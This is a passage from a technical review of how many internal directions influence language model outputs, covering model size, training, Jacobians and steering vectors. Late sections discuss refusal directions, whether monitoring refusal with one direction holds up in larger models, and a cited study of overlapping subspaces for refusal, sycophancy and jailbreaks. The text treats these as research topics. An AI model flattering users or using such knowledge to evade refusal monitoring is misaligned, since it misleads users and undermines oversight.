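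The largest remaining difference is between local and pooled counts. If each context had five influential directions of its own, 400 contexts would fill 2,000 dimensions. Real contexts surely share some directions, but the low similarities that Shafran and Geva found between contexts suggest the overlap is limited. A model could therefore have a local count of 5 and a pooled count near 2,000.

The smallest number in the table, 1 or 2, measures variance, not influence, and Guda's count of fewer than 20 is also based mostly on variance.

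These differences are large enough to explain most of the disagreement, although the step from local to pooled counts relies more on arithmetic than on direct measurement. The exact matrices behind the *FishBack* results could help test that step. For each layer of GPT-2 small, researchers could average the 100 matrices and compute the effective rank of the average. A rank close to the local median would mean that contexts mostly share their influential directions, while a rank close to 768 would mean that the directions change between contexts.

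## Does the number grow or shrink as models get larger?

The answer depends on which number we measure, because the count of influential directions can grow while their share of the model's width shrinks. For example, if a model of width 1,000 has 10 influential directions and a model of width 4,000 has 20, the count doubles but the share halves, from 1% to 0.5%. The count for a single behaviour, such as refusing a request, could change differently from both.

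The absolute count is the number of directions someone would have to interpret to cover every influential one. The share of width measures how small the influential subspace is relative to the full space. Someone who only wants to detect refusals needs the number of directions involved in refusal.

On small, fixed sets of prompts, the number of dimensions in the subspace hardly changes as models get wider, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. The number for refusal may rise slowly. However, the main studies that compare model sizes measure variance, gradient noise or autoencoder features. None computes the influence matrix at several widths, so their evidence about influence is only indirect.

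### Eighteen models from 7 to 120 billion parameters

Guda made the broadest comparison, with ten instruction-tuned models and eight base models (which have had no instruction tuning). Their widths range from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda recorded the state at the last token of each prompt and divided it into four perpendicular parts:

1. P lies along the unembedding vector of the token the model predicts.
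2. D lies along the directions in which the prompts differ most once P is gone.
3. S lies along the next group of high-variance directions, once P and D are gone.
4. F is everything else, and spans thousands of dimensions.

Guda sets the sizes of D and S by rounding participation ratios. On 224 prompts that call for a one-token answer, D's participation ratio averaged 4.0 in the instruction-tuned models, ranging from 2.3 to 5.0, and S's averaged 10.5. Guda also used 96 open-ended prompts, each a short story opening for the model to continue. The table shows D's participation ratio for the smaller and larger model in each family.

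| Family | Parameters | Width | One-token answers | One-token answers, base models | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 4.7 → 3.8 | 3.6 → 5.4 | 9.3 → 5.9 |
| Llama | 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 4.0 → 4.0 | 2.9 → 5.0 | 9.3 → 10.7 |
| Qwen | 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 3.7 → 4.3 | 5.3 → 4.9 | 14.3 → 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B → 120B | 2,880 → 2,880 | 2.3 → 3.2 | Not tested | 17.5 → 17.4 |

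The count rises in some pairs and falls in others. From width 4,096 to 8,192, the average for instruction-tuned models goes from 4.6 to 4.2, and the average for base models stays at about 4.9. If the count grew with the square root of width, it would be 41% higher at 8,192. As a share of width, the instruction-tuned count falls by about half, from 0.11% to 0.05%.

A slow rise could still have gone unnoticed, because there are only two or three models of each kind at these widths, and the three base models of width 4,096 range from 2.9 to 7.2. Across the ten instruction-tuned models, the correlation between width and D's count was 0.27, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be from about −0.4 to 0.8.

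### How the prompts limit the count

The participation ratio can't exceed the number of prompts minus one, because subtracting the average state removes one dimension. With 224 prompts the cap is 223, far above the measured values. The limited sample also lowers the ratio only slightly. If the prompts are independent, a true ratio of 4 would be measured as 3.9 and a true ratio of 8 as 7.7, so a doubling would be easy to see.

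The lack of variety among the prompts is a bigger problem. The 224 prompts are 14 questions, each worded 16 ways by combining four changes, such as paraphrasing the question or adding irrelevant text at the start. If each change shifted the state in the same way for every question, the count would be low even in a very wide model, because the states would span at most 17 dimensions, 13 for the differences between questions and 4 for the changes in wording.

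D's average rises to 13.6 on the open-ended prompts, which are more varied, and its highest value is 23.4, for Mixtral 8×7B. With only 96 prompts, sample size matters more here, and correcting for it would raise Mixtral's count to about 31. Guda concludes that the count depends on how many things the model has to distinguish in the prompts, not on the model's capacity. That reading is reasonable, but it means the study can't establish how many directions a wide model uses across everything it might read.

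Guda suggests that D stays narrow because the model reads out its prediction through a single linear map. The results for F count against this explanation. F is the part of the state least tied to the prediction, so the readout should not keep it from growing. But its participation ratio on the one-token prompts is between 33 and 65 in the instruction-tuned models, and the two widest models are in the lower half of that range, at 36 and 43. The fixed set of prompts is a simpler explanation for both results.

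The count would probably stay flat in untrained networks too. The participation ratio depends only on the dot products between pairs of states, and in wide random networks those dot products, divided by the width, barely change as the width increases. Guda tested only trained models, so the flat count may not result from training.

Guda finds that P holds little of the variation between prompts. Removing P therefore hardly changes the spectrum, and D's count is close to the participation ratio of the whole state. The study is good evidence that the activation covariance stays compact on a fixed set of prompts, but not that the influential subspace stays compact.

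### The large remainder is still needed

When Guda disturbed F once, at an early layer, the effect came mostly from the change in F's direction. Scrambling F while preserving its length moved the next-token probabilities by an average of 2.8 nats. Halving its length without changing its direction moved them by 0.05 nats, about as much as a random rotation of D.

A single change to D understates its importance because later layers can undo the change. The rotation turned D by about 100 degrees, but in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, D was within two degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Guda therefore ran another test on the open-ended prompts, rotating parts of the state about 70% of the way through the network at every generated token. The table shows how the outputs compared with the originals.

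| Directions rotated | Number | Essentially the same | Same kind of response, different content | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 2% | 50% | 42% | 6% |
| S | 16 | 10% | 77% | 9% | 4% |
| Highest-variance directions in F | 33 to 51 | 12% | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| Directions in F that change most between tokens | 64 (10 in Mistral 7B) | 0% | 5% | 2% | 92% |
| Random | 12 | 67% | 29% | 2% | 2% |

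D and S are the same size across models because Guda limited D to between 2 and 12 directions and S to between 4 and 16. The limits made no difference on the one-token prompts, but on the open-ended prompts the participation ratio used to set D's size averaged 22 at this layer, so D had the maximum of 12 directions in every model. S also reached its maximum of 16 in every model.

The fourth row shows that rotating at most 64 of the thousands of directions in F made most outputs incoherent. In a related test, Guda replaced F at each step with its value from one token earlier, and every output had changed by the second token in all ten models. F therefore contains a fairly small set of directions that the model needs to produce coherent output, and any count based on influence would have to include them.

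The rotations don't show which directions have the most influence for a push of a given size. A rotation moves the state further when the state has a large component in the rotated subspace, so rotating D or the changing directions in F was probably a larger push than rotating random directions. Most of Guda's rotation tests also used a fixed number of directions, so they can't show whether the influential part of F grows with width.

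### The effective alignment dimension

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks*, isolated the effect of width more cleanly. They trained 32-layer language models at six widths from 512 to 3,072, with the same data and training budget, and repeated the training eight times at each width. A quantity they call the effective alignment dimension rose from about 3–4 in the narrowest models to about 9–10 in the widest.

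The effective alignment dimension grew roughly with the square root of width. It increased by a factor of about 2.7 while width grew sixfold, and the square root of 6 is about 2.4. As a share of width, it fell by about half, from 0.7% to 0.3%. This pattern may not be general, since in six-layer Pythia models the effective alignment dimension rose from about 3 at width 128 to 14 at width 512, slightly faster than width.

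Despite its name, this quantity does not count directions. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal state for one text, with mean μ and covariance Σ across texts. Zhang and colleagues define two ratios,

d∥ = ‖μ‖⁴ / (μᵀΣμ) and d₂ = ‖μ‖⁴ / tr(Σ²),

and take the smaller one. Both compare the part of the gradient that texts share with the part that varies between them, so the result is a signal-to-noise ratio.

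An example with three coordinates shows the difference. Suppose the gradient varies independently in each coordinate, with a variance of 0.01.

| Mean gradient | Effective alignment dimension | Participation ratio of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 400 | 1.01 |

The effective alignment dimension reaches 400 in a space with only three dimensions, so dividing it by the width does not give a literal fraction of the dimensions. (The last column uses E[qqᵀ], without subtracting the mean.) As the shared part of the gradient grows, the effective alignment dimension rises and the number of gradient directions falls. The increase that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore occur whether the number of influential directions rises, stays flat or falls.

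Their measurements do bear on whether directions stay the same across inputs. They averaged the gradient over one batch of texts and then over another, and checked how often the two averages had a negative dot product. With one text in each batch, this happened 28.5% of the time at width 512 and 22.7% at width 3,072. With eight texts in each, it happened 0.7% of the time at width 512 and less than 0.1% at width 3,072. Wider models thus have a more consistent average gradient, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the same direction across many texts. But this result concerns only the direction that would reduce the training loss, and the others could still change from text to text.

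The same kind of data could be used to count the influential directions themselves. If researchers take gradients for one token at a time, sampling each token from the model's own predictions, the average of qqᵀ is exactly G, the KL-weighted influence matrix. The participation ratio of G at each of the six widths would be direct evidence of how the number of influential directions changes with model size.

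### Two Gemma models with the same count

Sarkar and Deka report that Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B each have exactly 328 influential features, although the 9B model has about three and a half times as many parameters. They compared layers at a similar relative depth, layer 12 of 26 in the 2B model and layer 20 of 42 in the 9B model.

The equality follows from the method, as it does between layers of the 2B model. Each model has its own threshold, set to select the top 2% of 16,384 features, so even an untrained model would give 328. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this. They base their claim on the distribution of scores, which they say has the same shape in both models, and offer three comparisons:

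- When they applied the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model's scores, 336 features passed, compared with 328 in the 9B model.
- When they varied the threshold from a tenth of its original value to ten times that value, the ratio between the two models' counts stayed between 0.95 and 1.00.
- The share of features below the threshold was 97.95% in one model and 97.93% in the other.

The third comparison adds little to the first, since 336 features out of 16,384 is 2.05%. The second comparison is more informative because it covers a hundredfold range of thresholds. It suggests that influence is spread over features similarly in both models.

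However, the 9B threshold is 4.46 × 10⁻⁵, about 12 times the one Sarkar and Deka give for the same layer of the 2B model in their main experiment. Raising a threshold twelvefold should leave far fewer than 328 features, yet 336 passed. The two experiments must have scored features on different scales, which makes the match between the models hard to interpret.

Even a perfect match would be little evidence about the number of dimensions. Sarkar and Deka tested only one dictionary size on the 9B model, and 328 features is only 16% of the plateau of 1,990 they estimated for the 2B model. Two models could have equal counts at this dictionary size and very different plateaus. If the plateau were the same in both, it would be 86% of the model's width in the 2B model and 56% in the 9B model. Checking whether it is the same would require larger dictionaries for the 9B model, which they estimate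 would take 24 to 48 hours on an A100 GPU.

Sarkar and Deka also argue on theoretical grounds that the count stays constant. In their view, the number of independent computations depends on the variety of the text, so a larger model performs the same computations more accurately. But their formal result assumes that the number of computations stops growing once a model is large enough, which is the point in dispute. A larger model may also do things with the same text that a smaller one can't, such as solving a problem whose answer the smaller model has to guess.

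Other evidence suggests that the number of directions needed for varied text rises with width. Quemy's six models needed 70–90% of their width to predict text well. If wider models need the same share, doubling the width would roughly double the number of directions. This is compatible with Guda's flat result, because a wider model could use more directions overall without needing more of them to distinguish 14 questions.

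### Directions for refusal

The best evidence on a single behaviour concerns refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of perpendicular directions in which each direction, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights, controls whether a model refuses a request. They found sets of up to five directions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

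Larger models seem to support more of these directions. As the researchers added directions in four Qwen 2.5 models, more mixtures of those directions failed to control refusal, and failures increased fastest in the smaller models. Because the increase was gradual, the largest workable set at each model size depends on how many failures we are willing to accept.

Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that wider models have more room for perpendicular directions. The width rises from 1,536 in the 1.5B model to 5,120 in the 14B model, but even 1,536 dimensions are ample for five perpendicular directions, so a lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Interference with other features may matter more. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.026 at width 1,536 and 0.014 at width 5,120, so refusal can overlap less with other features in a wider model.

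The number of directions could grow with model size and still shrink as a share of the model's width. If the 1.5B model has five refusal directions, the 14B model would need about 17 to have the same share.

These counts are probably minimums, because Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target responses in every search, and they note that other regions of the state might also control refusal. Perpendicular directions can be less independent than they seem, because later layers mix them. The researchers found several directions that passed a stricter test of independence, but they compared model sizes using perpendicular ones.

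If the trend is real, monitoring refusal with one direction may miss more of the mechanism in larger models. That does not establish whether probes become less accurate or steering less effective as models grow.

### Fine-tuning in fewer dimensions

An older result appears to show that dimension falls with size. In 2020, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta studied how many numbers researchers need to adjust when they fine-tune a language model. They wrote the model's weights as

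θ = θ₀ + Rz,

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, R is a fixed random matrix and z is a short list of numbers. Only z changes during fine-tuning. They defined the intrinsic dimension as the length of the shortest z that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. About 200 numbers were enough to teach a RoBERTa model to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, and larger models generally needed fewer numbers than smaller ones.

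This intrinsic dimension belongs to parameter space, which has one coordinate for every weight in the model. A point in parameter space is an entire model, whereas a point in the residual stream is one model's state at one token. A few dimensions in parameter space can correspond to many in the residual stream. For example, suppose we add zR to one weight matrix, where R is a fixed matrix and z is a single number we can vary. If the input to that weight matrix is h, its output changes by zRh, so 100 different inputs can produce changes in 100 different directions.

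Adjusting one parameter dimension can therefore move the model's internal states along as many directions as its width allows. The 2020 result suggests that larger pretrained models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task, but it is not evidence that fewer directions in their internal states influence the output.

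## Does the number grow or shrink during training?

Training seems to reduce the number of directions that influence a model's final state. In OLMo 3 7B, the count fell from about 326 before pretraining to about 42 after it. The dimension of the activations, by contrast, drops, rises and drops again during pretraining in several model families, and later stages of training can raise or lower it.

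### Jacobians multiplied across layers

The OLMo figures come from Fernando and Guitchounts, who computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. A layer's Jacobian describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers shows how a small change at the start of the network changes the final state. The table shows the effective rank of that product.

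| Model | Width | End-to-end effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 4,096 | About 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fully pretrained | 4,096 | About 42 |

The untrained OLMo is the baseline. It is as deep as the trained model, so depth alone can't explain the difference between them. The trained model's greater confidence can't explain it either, because the product stops at the final state, before the softmax. For the same reason, the count includes changes to the final state that hardly affect the prediction.

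Fernando and Guitchounts describe the trained value as "two orders of magnitude below initialization". That is true only if we compare the trained network's full product, at 42, with a single untrained layer, at about 4,006. The full product falls about eightfold during training, from 326 to 42.

The true fall could be larger than the measured one. To save computation, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values each time they multiplied in another layer, so no count for these OLMo products could exceed 512. This limit probably lowered the untrained network's count much more than the trained network's, because the untrained network's spectrum is nearly flat.

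It is also unclear whether the products use a separate Jacobian for each passage or the average over all 1,000. A later test in the same paper uses averages and gives 7.1 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma, so the main figures probably use averages too. (The same test gives 55.5 for OLMo instead of 42, which would make the fall sixfold.)

Averaging the Jacobian over inputs can lower the count, because effects with opposite signs cancel, but it can also raise it. Suppose a layer multiplies x₁ by 10 on half of the inputs and x₂ by 10 on the other half, leaving the other coordinate unchanged each time. The effective rank is 1.06 on every input, but the averaged Jacobian multiplies both coordinates by 5.5 and has an effective rank of 2.

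*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by treating each input separately. It freezes every nonlinearity at its value for one input, which makes the model an exactly linear map for that input. The dimension of this map also falls steadily as it covers more layers. For Llama 3.2 3B, its stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them) ends up between about 1 and 3. However, freezing the nonlinearities leaves out part of the model's response to a perturbation, so this is only indirect support.

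Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions "survive end-to-end", but effective rank measures how unequal the directions are and can be low even when many get through. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and 99 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 1.1, yet a push along any of the other 99 directions keeps its full size. The count also leaves out effects on later tokens.

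The effective rank depends on where the change enters the network. It is 436 for a change entering Llama's last layer and drops towards 6.7 as the product takes in earlier layers. Individual weight matrices may narrow far less than the product. In a 12-layer transformer, *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) counted how many singular values make up 99% of the sum of squares in each attention matrix. That number fell only from about 590 to between 550 and 575 over 30,000 training steps.

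### Non-normal layers

Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the collapse to non-normal layers. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. The two-variable circuit in the discussion of mouse decisions is non-normal. Its matrix, which updates the choice signal y and the residual signal z, has the rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5).

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 and 0.5, so every push eventually fades. But its eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (5, −1), are only 11 degrees apart, and a push to z causes a larger change in y before it fades. If we replace the 2 with 0, the eigenvalues stay the same, but the eigenvectors become perpendicular and the temporary growth disappears. The effective rank rises from 1.05 to 1.73 because a change in z no longer becomes mostly a change in y.

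The same separation works for any square matrix. The Schur decomposition rotates the coordinates so that every entry below the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues lie on the diagonal, and the entries above it form the non-normal part. Fernando and Guitchounts rescaled that part in every layer, left the eigenvalues alone, and multiplied the layers again.

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
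|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

In the untrained OLMo, the same changes made little difference. The learned non-normal part therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the narrowing. Without that part, Llama's effective rank is still only 1.1% of the width. OLMo's effective rank returns almost to its untrained level, although the limit of 512 applies to both numbers.

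Replacing each non-normal part with a random matrix of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, which suggests that the arrangement of the entries matters more than their size. But adding a random matrix also changes the eigenvalues, so this comparison is less clean than the first.

Another control kept each layer's triangular matrix but replaced the rotation with a random one. Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, while OLMo's rose to 305. The collapse in OLMo therefore seems to depend on how the layers line up with one another.

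To rule out the skip connection as the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts also subtracted the identity matrix from each Jacobian, rescaled the non-normal part and added the identity back. This check adds little because it is mathematically the same as the earlier test: subtracting the identity lowers every eigenvalue by 1 but leaves the non-normal part unchanged. The results probably differ slightly because a matrix has a different triangular form for each ordering of its eigenvalues.

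Training increases non-normality most in the early and middle layers. The overlap between the directions a layer responds to most and those it writes to most is 1 for a normal matrix. Over OLMo's training, the average overlap fell from 0.64 to 0.43 in early layers, from 0.95 to 0.65 in middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in late layers.

The paper also emphasises that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotations. About 99% of the eigenvalues of a random real matrix of width 4,096 would also be complex, so the 98% figure alone is not evidence of learned structure.

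All of these tests edit matrices. Nobody ran a model without its non-normal part, so the tests help explain why the count is low but not how the narrowing affects the model's behaviour.

### The dimension of the activations

Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for a link between activity and influence. They grouped the residual stream's coordinates by how strongly their activity was correlated, and tested whether coordinates linked to several groups had more effect on the next state. They found this in none of OLMo's 32 layers before training, in 14 layers a third of the way through, and in 24 at the end. But activity is a weak guide to influence even after training, because the typical difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation and the relationship was reversed in 13 of Gemma's 42 layers.

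The number of dimensions along which activations vary can rise during training while the number that influence the output falls. Suppose the activations have three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Before training, they vary only along x₁, but the output responds equally to all three coordinates. After training, they vary equally along all three, but the output responds only to x₃. The activation count has risen from 1 to 3, while the influence count has fallen from 3 to 1.

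The main study of activations during training is by Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They gave saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models thousands of web texts, recorded the final state of each text's last token, and computed the effective rank of the covariance. They found three phases:

1. In the warmup phase, while the learning rate is still rising, the effective rank collapses. The model's text at this stage is repetitive and ignores the context.
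2. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the effective rank grows two- to threefold. The model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data.
3. In the "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates in the leading directions and the effective rank falls. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, comes in this phase.

The phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both intermediate and final layers. The expansion and compression phases can repeat, as they did late in the training of OLMo-2 7B.

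Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a small linear model. The model first separates the most common tokens, and its representations then spread out as it becomes more confident about them. Because it has fewer dimensions than tokens, it later separates the rare tokens by reusing directions it already has. Each singular value grows in proportion to its current size, so the largest grow fastest and the effective rank falls. The final compression disappeared when the researchers made all tokens equally common or gave the model about as many dimensions as tokens. Ordinary training can therefore produce the phases, but a linear model is too simple to show why they occur in transformers.

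Other training runs give mixed support. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports a similar expansion and compression, with stronger compression in models that first trained on formal logic. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds, using a measure from information theory, that OLMo-2 7B first expands its representations and then slowly compresses them, while models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress theirs. In *NITP* (2026), however, the last layer's effective rank fell rapidly under ordinary training and never recovered. That study pooled all the tokens in a batch, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last token of each text, which may explain part of the difference.

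A falling dimension doesn't necessarily mean that a model is learning. Across Li and colleagues' checkpoints, effective rank and accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had a correlation of −0.62 to −0.89, depending on the model. But both change as training goes on, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. *MSign* (2026) describes a run in which the stable rank of the weights dropped sharply at around step 20,000, just as the gradients began to explode and training failed.

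Neither Li and colleagues nor Fernando and Guitchounts report both counts for the same checkpoints. Since OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout training, researchers could compute both counts for each one and see whether influence also expands in the middle of training.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of activations in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, through three such stages. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

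The fall coincided with a narrower range of answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before, but less likely to do so in 256 attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search more widely, but a comparison within one training run can't establish that.

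The number does not always change in these directions. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on numerical time series and found that the effective rank of its states on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25. The model also became much worse at predicting text, so the lower dimension accompanied forgetting. By contrast, Guda's instruction-tuned and base models had similarly low activation counts on a fixed set of prompts.

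None of these results shows how fine-tuning changes the influential subspace. Fernando and Guitchounts examined an instruction-tuned Gemma but not its base version, and their OLMo checkpoints all come from pretraining.

### Dominant directions and useful ones

Research on how networks learn is a reason for caution about low-dimensional findings in general. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) studied the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, so the directions they describe are in parameter space. They compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

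In image classifiers with ten classes, almost all of the gradient soon lay in the span of the ten leading eigenvectors, even in a network with about 90,000 weights. This subspace changed little over hundreds of steps. Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning might happen mostly inside it.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this by discarding part of every update. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part inside the dominant subspace, but it fell as fast as in ordinary training when they kept only the part outside it, which was a small fraction of each update. They began discarding well before training had finished, at an accuracy of about 53% for one image classifier and 69% for a small transformer.

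When a loss is shaped like a steep-sided valley, the gradient can lie mostly along a direction that offers little further reduction in the loss. For example, if the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and training has reached x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. But moving x to zero lowers the loss by only 0.05, while moving y to zero lowers it by 0.5.

In stochastic gradient descent, each update uses a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise keeps pushing x, the position across the valley, away from zero. The gradient therefore keeps pointing across the valley, although useful progress is along it. When Song and colleagues computed each update from all the training data, with a small step size, the gradient's alignment with the dominant subspace quickly disappeared.

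*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines trained a network together. The dominant subspace still matters for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) discarded the dominant part from the start, and training often became unstable at high learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts separately and found that the dominant part mainly affected stability while the rest mainly affected speed.

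A small subspace can be enough for learning if researchers define it differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) defined subspaces using the matrix that relates a network's final weights to its initial ones. The network could learn within about 300 of the directions along which training shrinks differences between starting points, but it needed about 4,000 from the large group of directions that training leaves almost unchanged.

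Li and colleagues found a similar gap between dominant and useful directions in activations. They either removed the highest-variance directions from a model's activations or kept only those, then tested the model on SciQ, where guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
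| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

They conclude that the models need the full spectrum, but the results support only the narrower claim that the 50 directions with the most variance are neither necessary nor sufficient for this test. Fifty directions chosen by influence might do much better.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) comes closer to counting the useful directions. It trained small transformers on a toy task that they first memorise and only later learn to generalise, and counted the fewest directions of each weight matrix needed to keep 99% of test accuracy. For the matrix that encodes the input tokens, the average fell from 19.4 to 7.7 between steps 10,000 and 20,000, as more of the networks began to generalise. Covering 99% of that matrix's squared singular values still took about 30 directions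 at the end of training, so a count based on size alone would be about four times too high.

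## Does a small influential subspace make a model easier to steer?

A small influential subspace makes some parts of steering easier and others harder. When a few directions carry most of the influence, people can find an effective steering vector from less data, and less of that vector lies in directions that have little effect. But behaviours that depend on the same few directions are hard to change separately. Many different vectors also have the same effect, so a vector that works may not match how the model represents the concept. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to steer, and none of their comparisons was designed to count influential directions.

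### Less to search and less to waste

We can split any steering vector into a part inside the influential subspace and a part outside it. If the outside part has no effect and the inside part holds a share s of the vector's squared length, a vector of length α works like one of length α√s that lies entirely inside. In a model of width 4,096 with 30 influential directions, s averages 30/4,096 for a random vector, so that vector would have to be about 12 times as long as one inside the subspace to have an effect of similar size. The model's text becomes less fluent as the steering vector gets longer.

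Knowing the subspace also reduces the data needed. Suppose the ideal steering vector has length 1, and our estimate of it has an error with variance 0.001 in each coordinate. Over 4,096 coordinates, the squared error adds up to about 4.1, and the estimate has a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the ideal vector. If we know that the ideal vector lies in a particular 128-dimensional subspace, we can discard the part of the estimate outside it. The squared error falls to 0.128 and the similarity rises to 0.94.

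Shafran and Geva tested steering within an influential subspace on four models. For each of 50 concepts, they averaged the KL-weighted influence matrix over example texts, counting effects on the current prediction and the next seven. They then trained a linear probe restricted to the span of that average's leading eigenvectors and used the probe's direction as a steering vector. With 128 eigenvectors, these "causal probes" steered better than ordinary probes in all four models, as measured by a score that combined how strongly the text expressed the concept with how fluent it was.

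| Model | Influential directions per context (median participation ratio) | Median improvement over ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.3 | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.8 | 118% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 17% |

The two models with the fewest influential directions gained the most, as expected if more of an ordinary probe's length falls outside the subspace when the subspace is smaller. But with only four models, this pattern would occur by chance about one time in six. The table also shows how much knowing the subspace helps, not how easy each model is to steer.

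Restricting the search corrected a weakness of probes but gave little advantage over the simplest common method, which takes a difference of averages. Vectors from that method often steered about as well as the causal probes, and computing them requires no Jacobian.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Even a push that stays inside the influential subspace can fail. Shafran and Geva show why by writing its effect as a product of three factors. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses a concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and a 0 for every other token. To first order, a push v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by

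σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × corrₚ(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how far the push moves the scores of plausible tokens. It equals the square root of vᵀGv, so it is large only when v lies along influential directions.

The second factor, responsiveness, depends only on the total probability P of the concept's tokens, not on the push. It equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 50%, about 0.1 when P is 1%, and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. A push of the same capacity and alignment therefore has 50 times more effect when P is 50% than when it is 0.01%.

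The third factor, alignment, is the correlation between the concept's tokens and the score changes. It is negative if the push raises the scores of other tokens instead.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors by shifting the internal states produced by 16,000 web texts along difference-of-averages vectors, then comparing the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Responsiveness also limited how far steering could go. When the shifts were small enough to keep the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

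A small influential subspace helps only with capacity, and it may come with poor alignment. Shafran and Geva took the direction that best promoted a concept in one context and used it in another. Its alignment was less than a tenth of that of the best direction for the new context in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers. The early layers also had the fewest influential directions, with 8 to 13 per context compared with 37 to 97 in the deepest layers they tested. So in these models, a fixed steering vector carried over worst in the layers where the influential subspace was smallest.

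Alignment also differs between positions in the same text. Shafran and Geva gave a model the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed it towards the answer "green". The last token had the highest capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. The earlier word "green" had an alignment of 0.88, and the estimated effect of a push there was 3.2 times that of a push at the last token.

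### Behaviours that share directions

If a context has k influential directions, there are at most k independent ways to change the output. Suppose two behaviours each involve five directions chosen at random from a model's 4,096-dimensional space. A standard measure of their overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces, which on average equals five divided by the dimension of the space. The expected overlap is therefore 0.1%. If both behaviours have to fit into the same 30 influential directions, it rises to 17%, and steering one would be much more likely to affect the other.

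*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (ICML 2026) found this kind of interference in instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study represented refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as separate low-dimensional subspaces of the activations. Interventions on one behaviour changed the others, and the side effects tended to be larger when two subspaces overlapped more.

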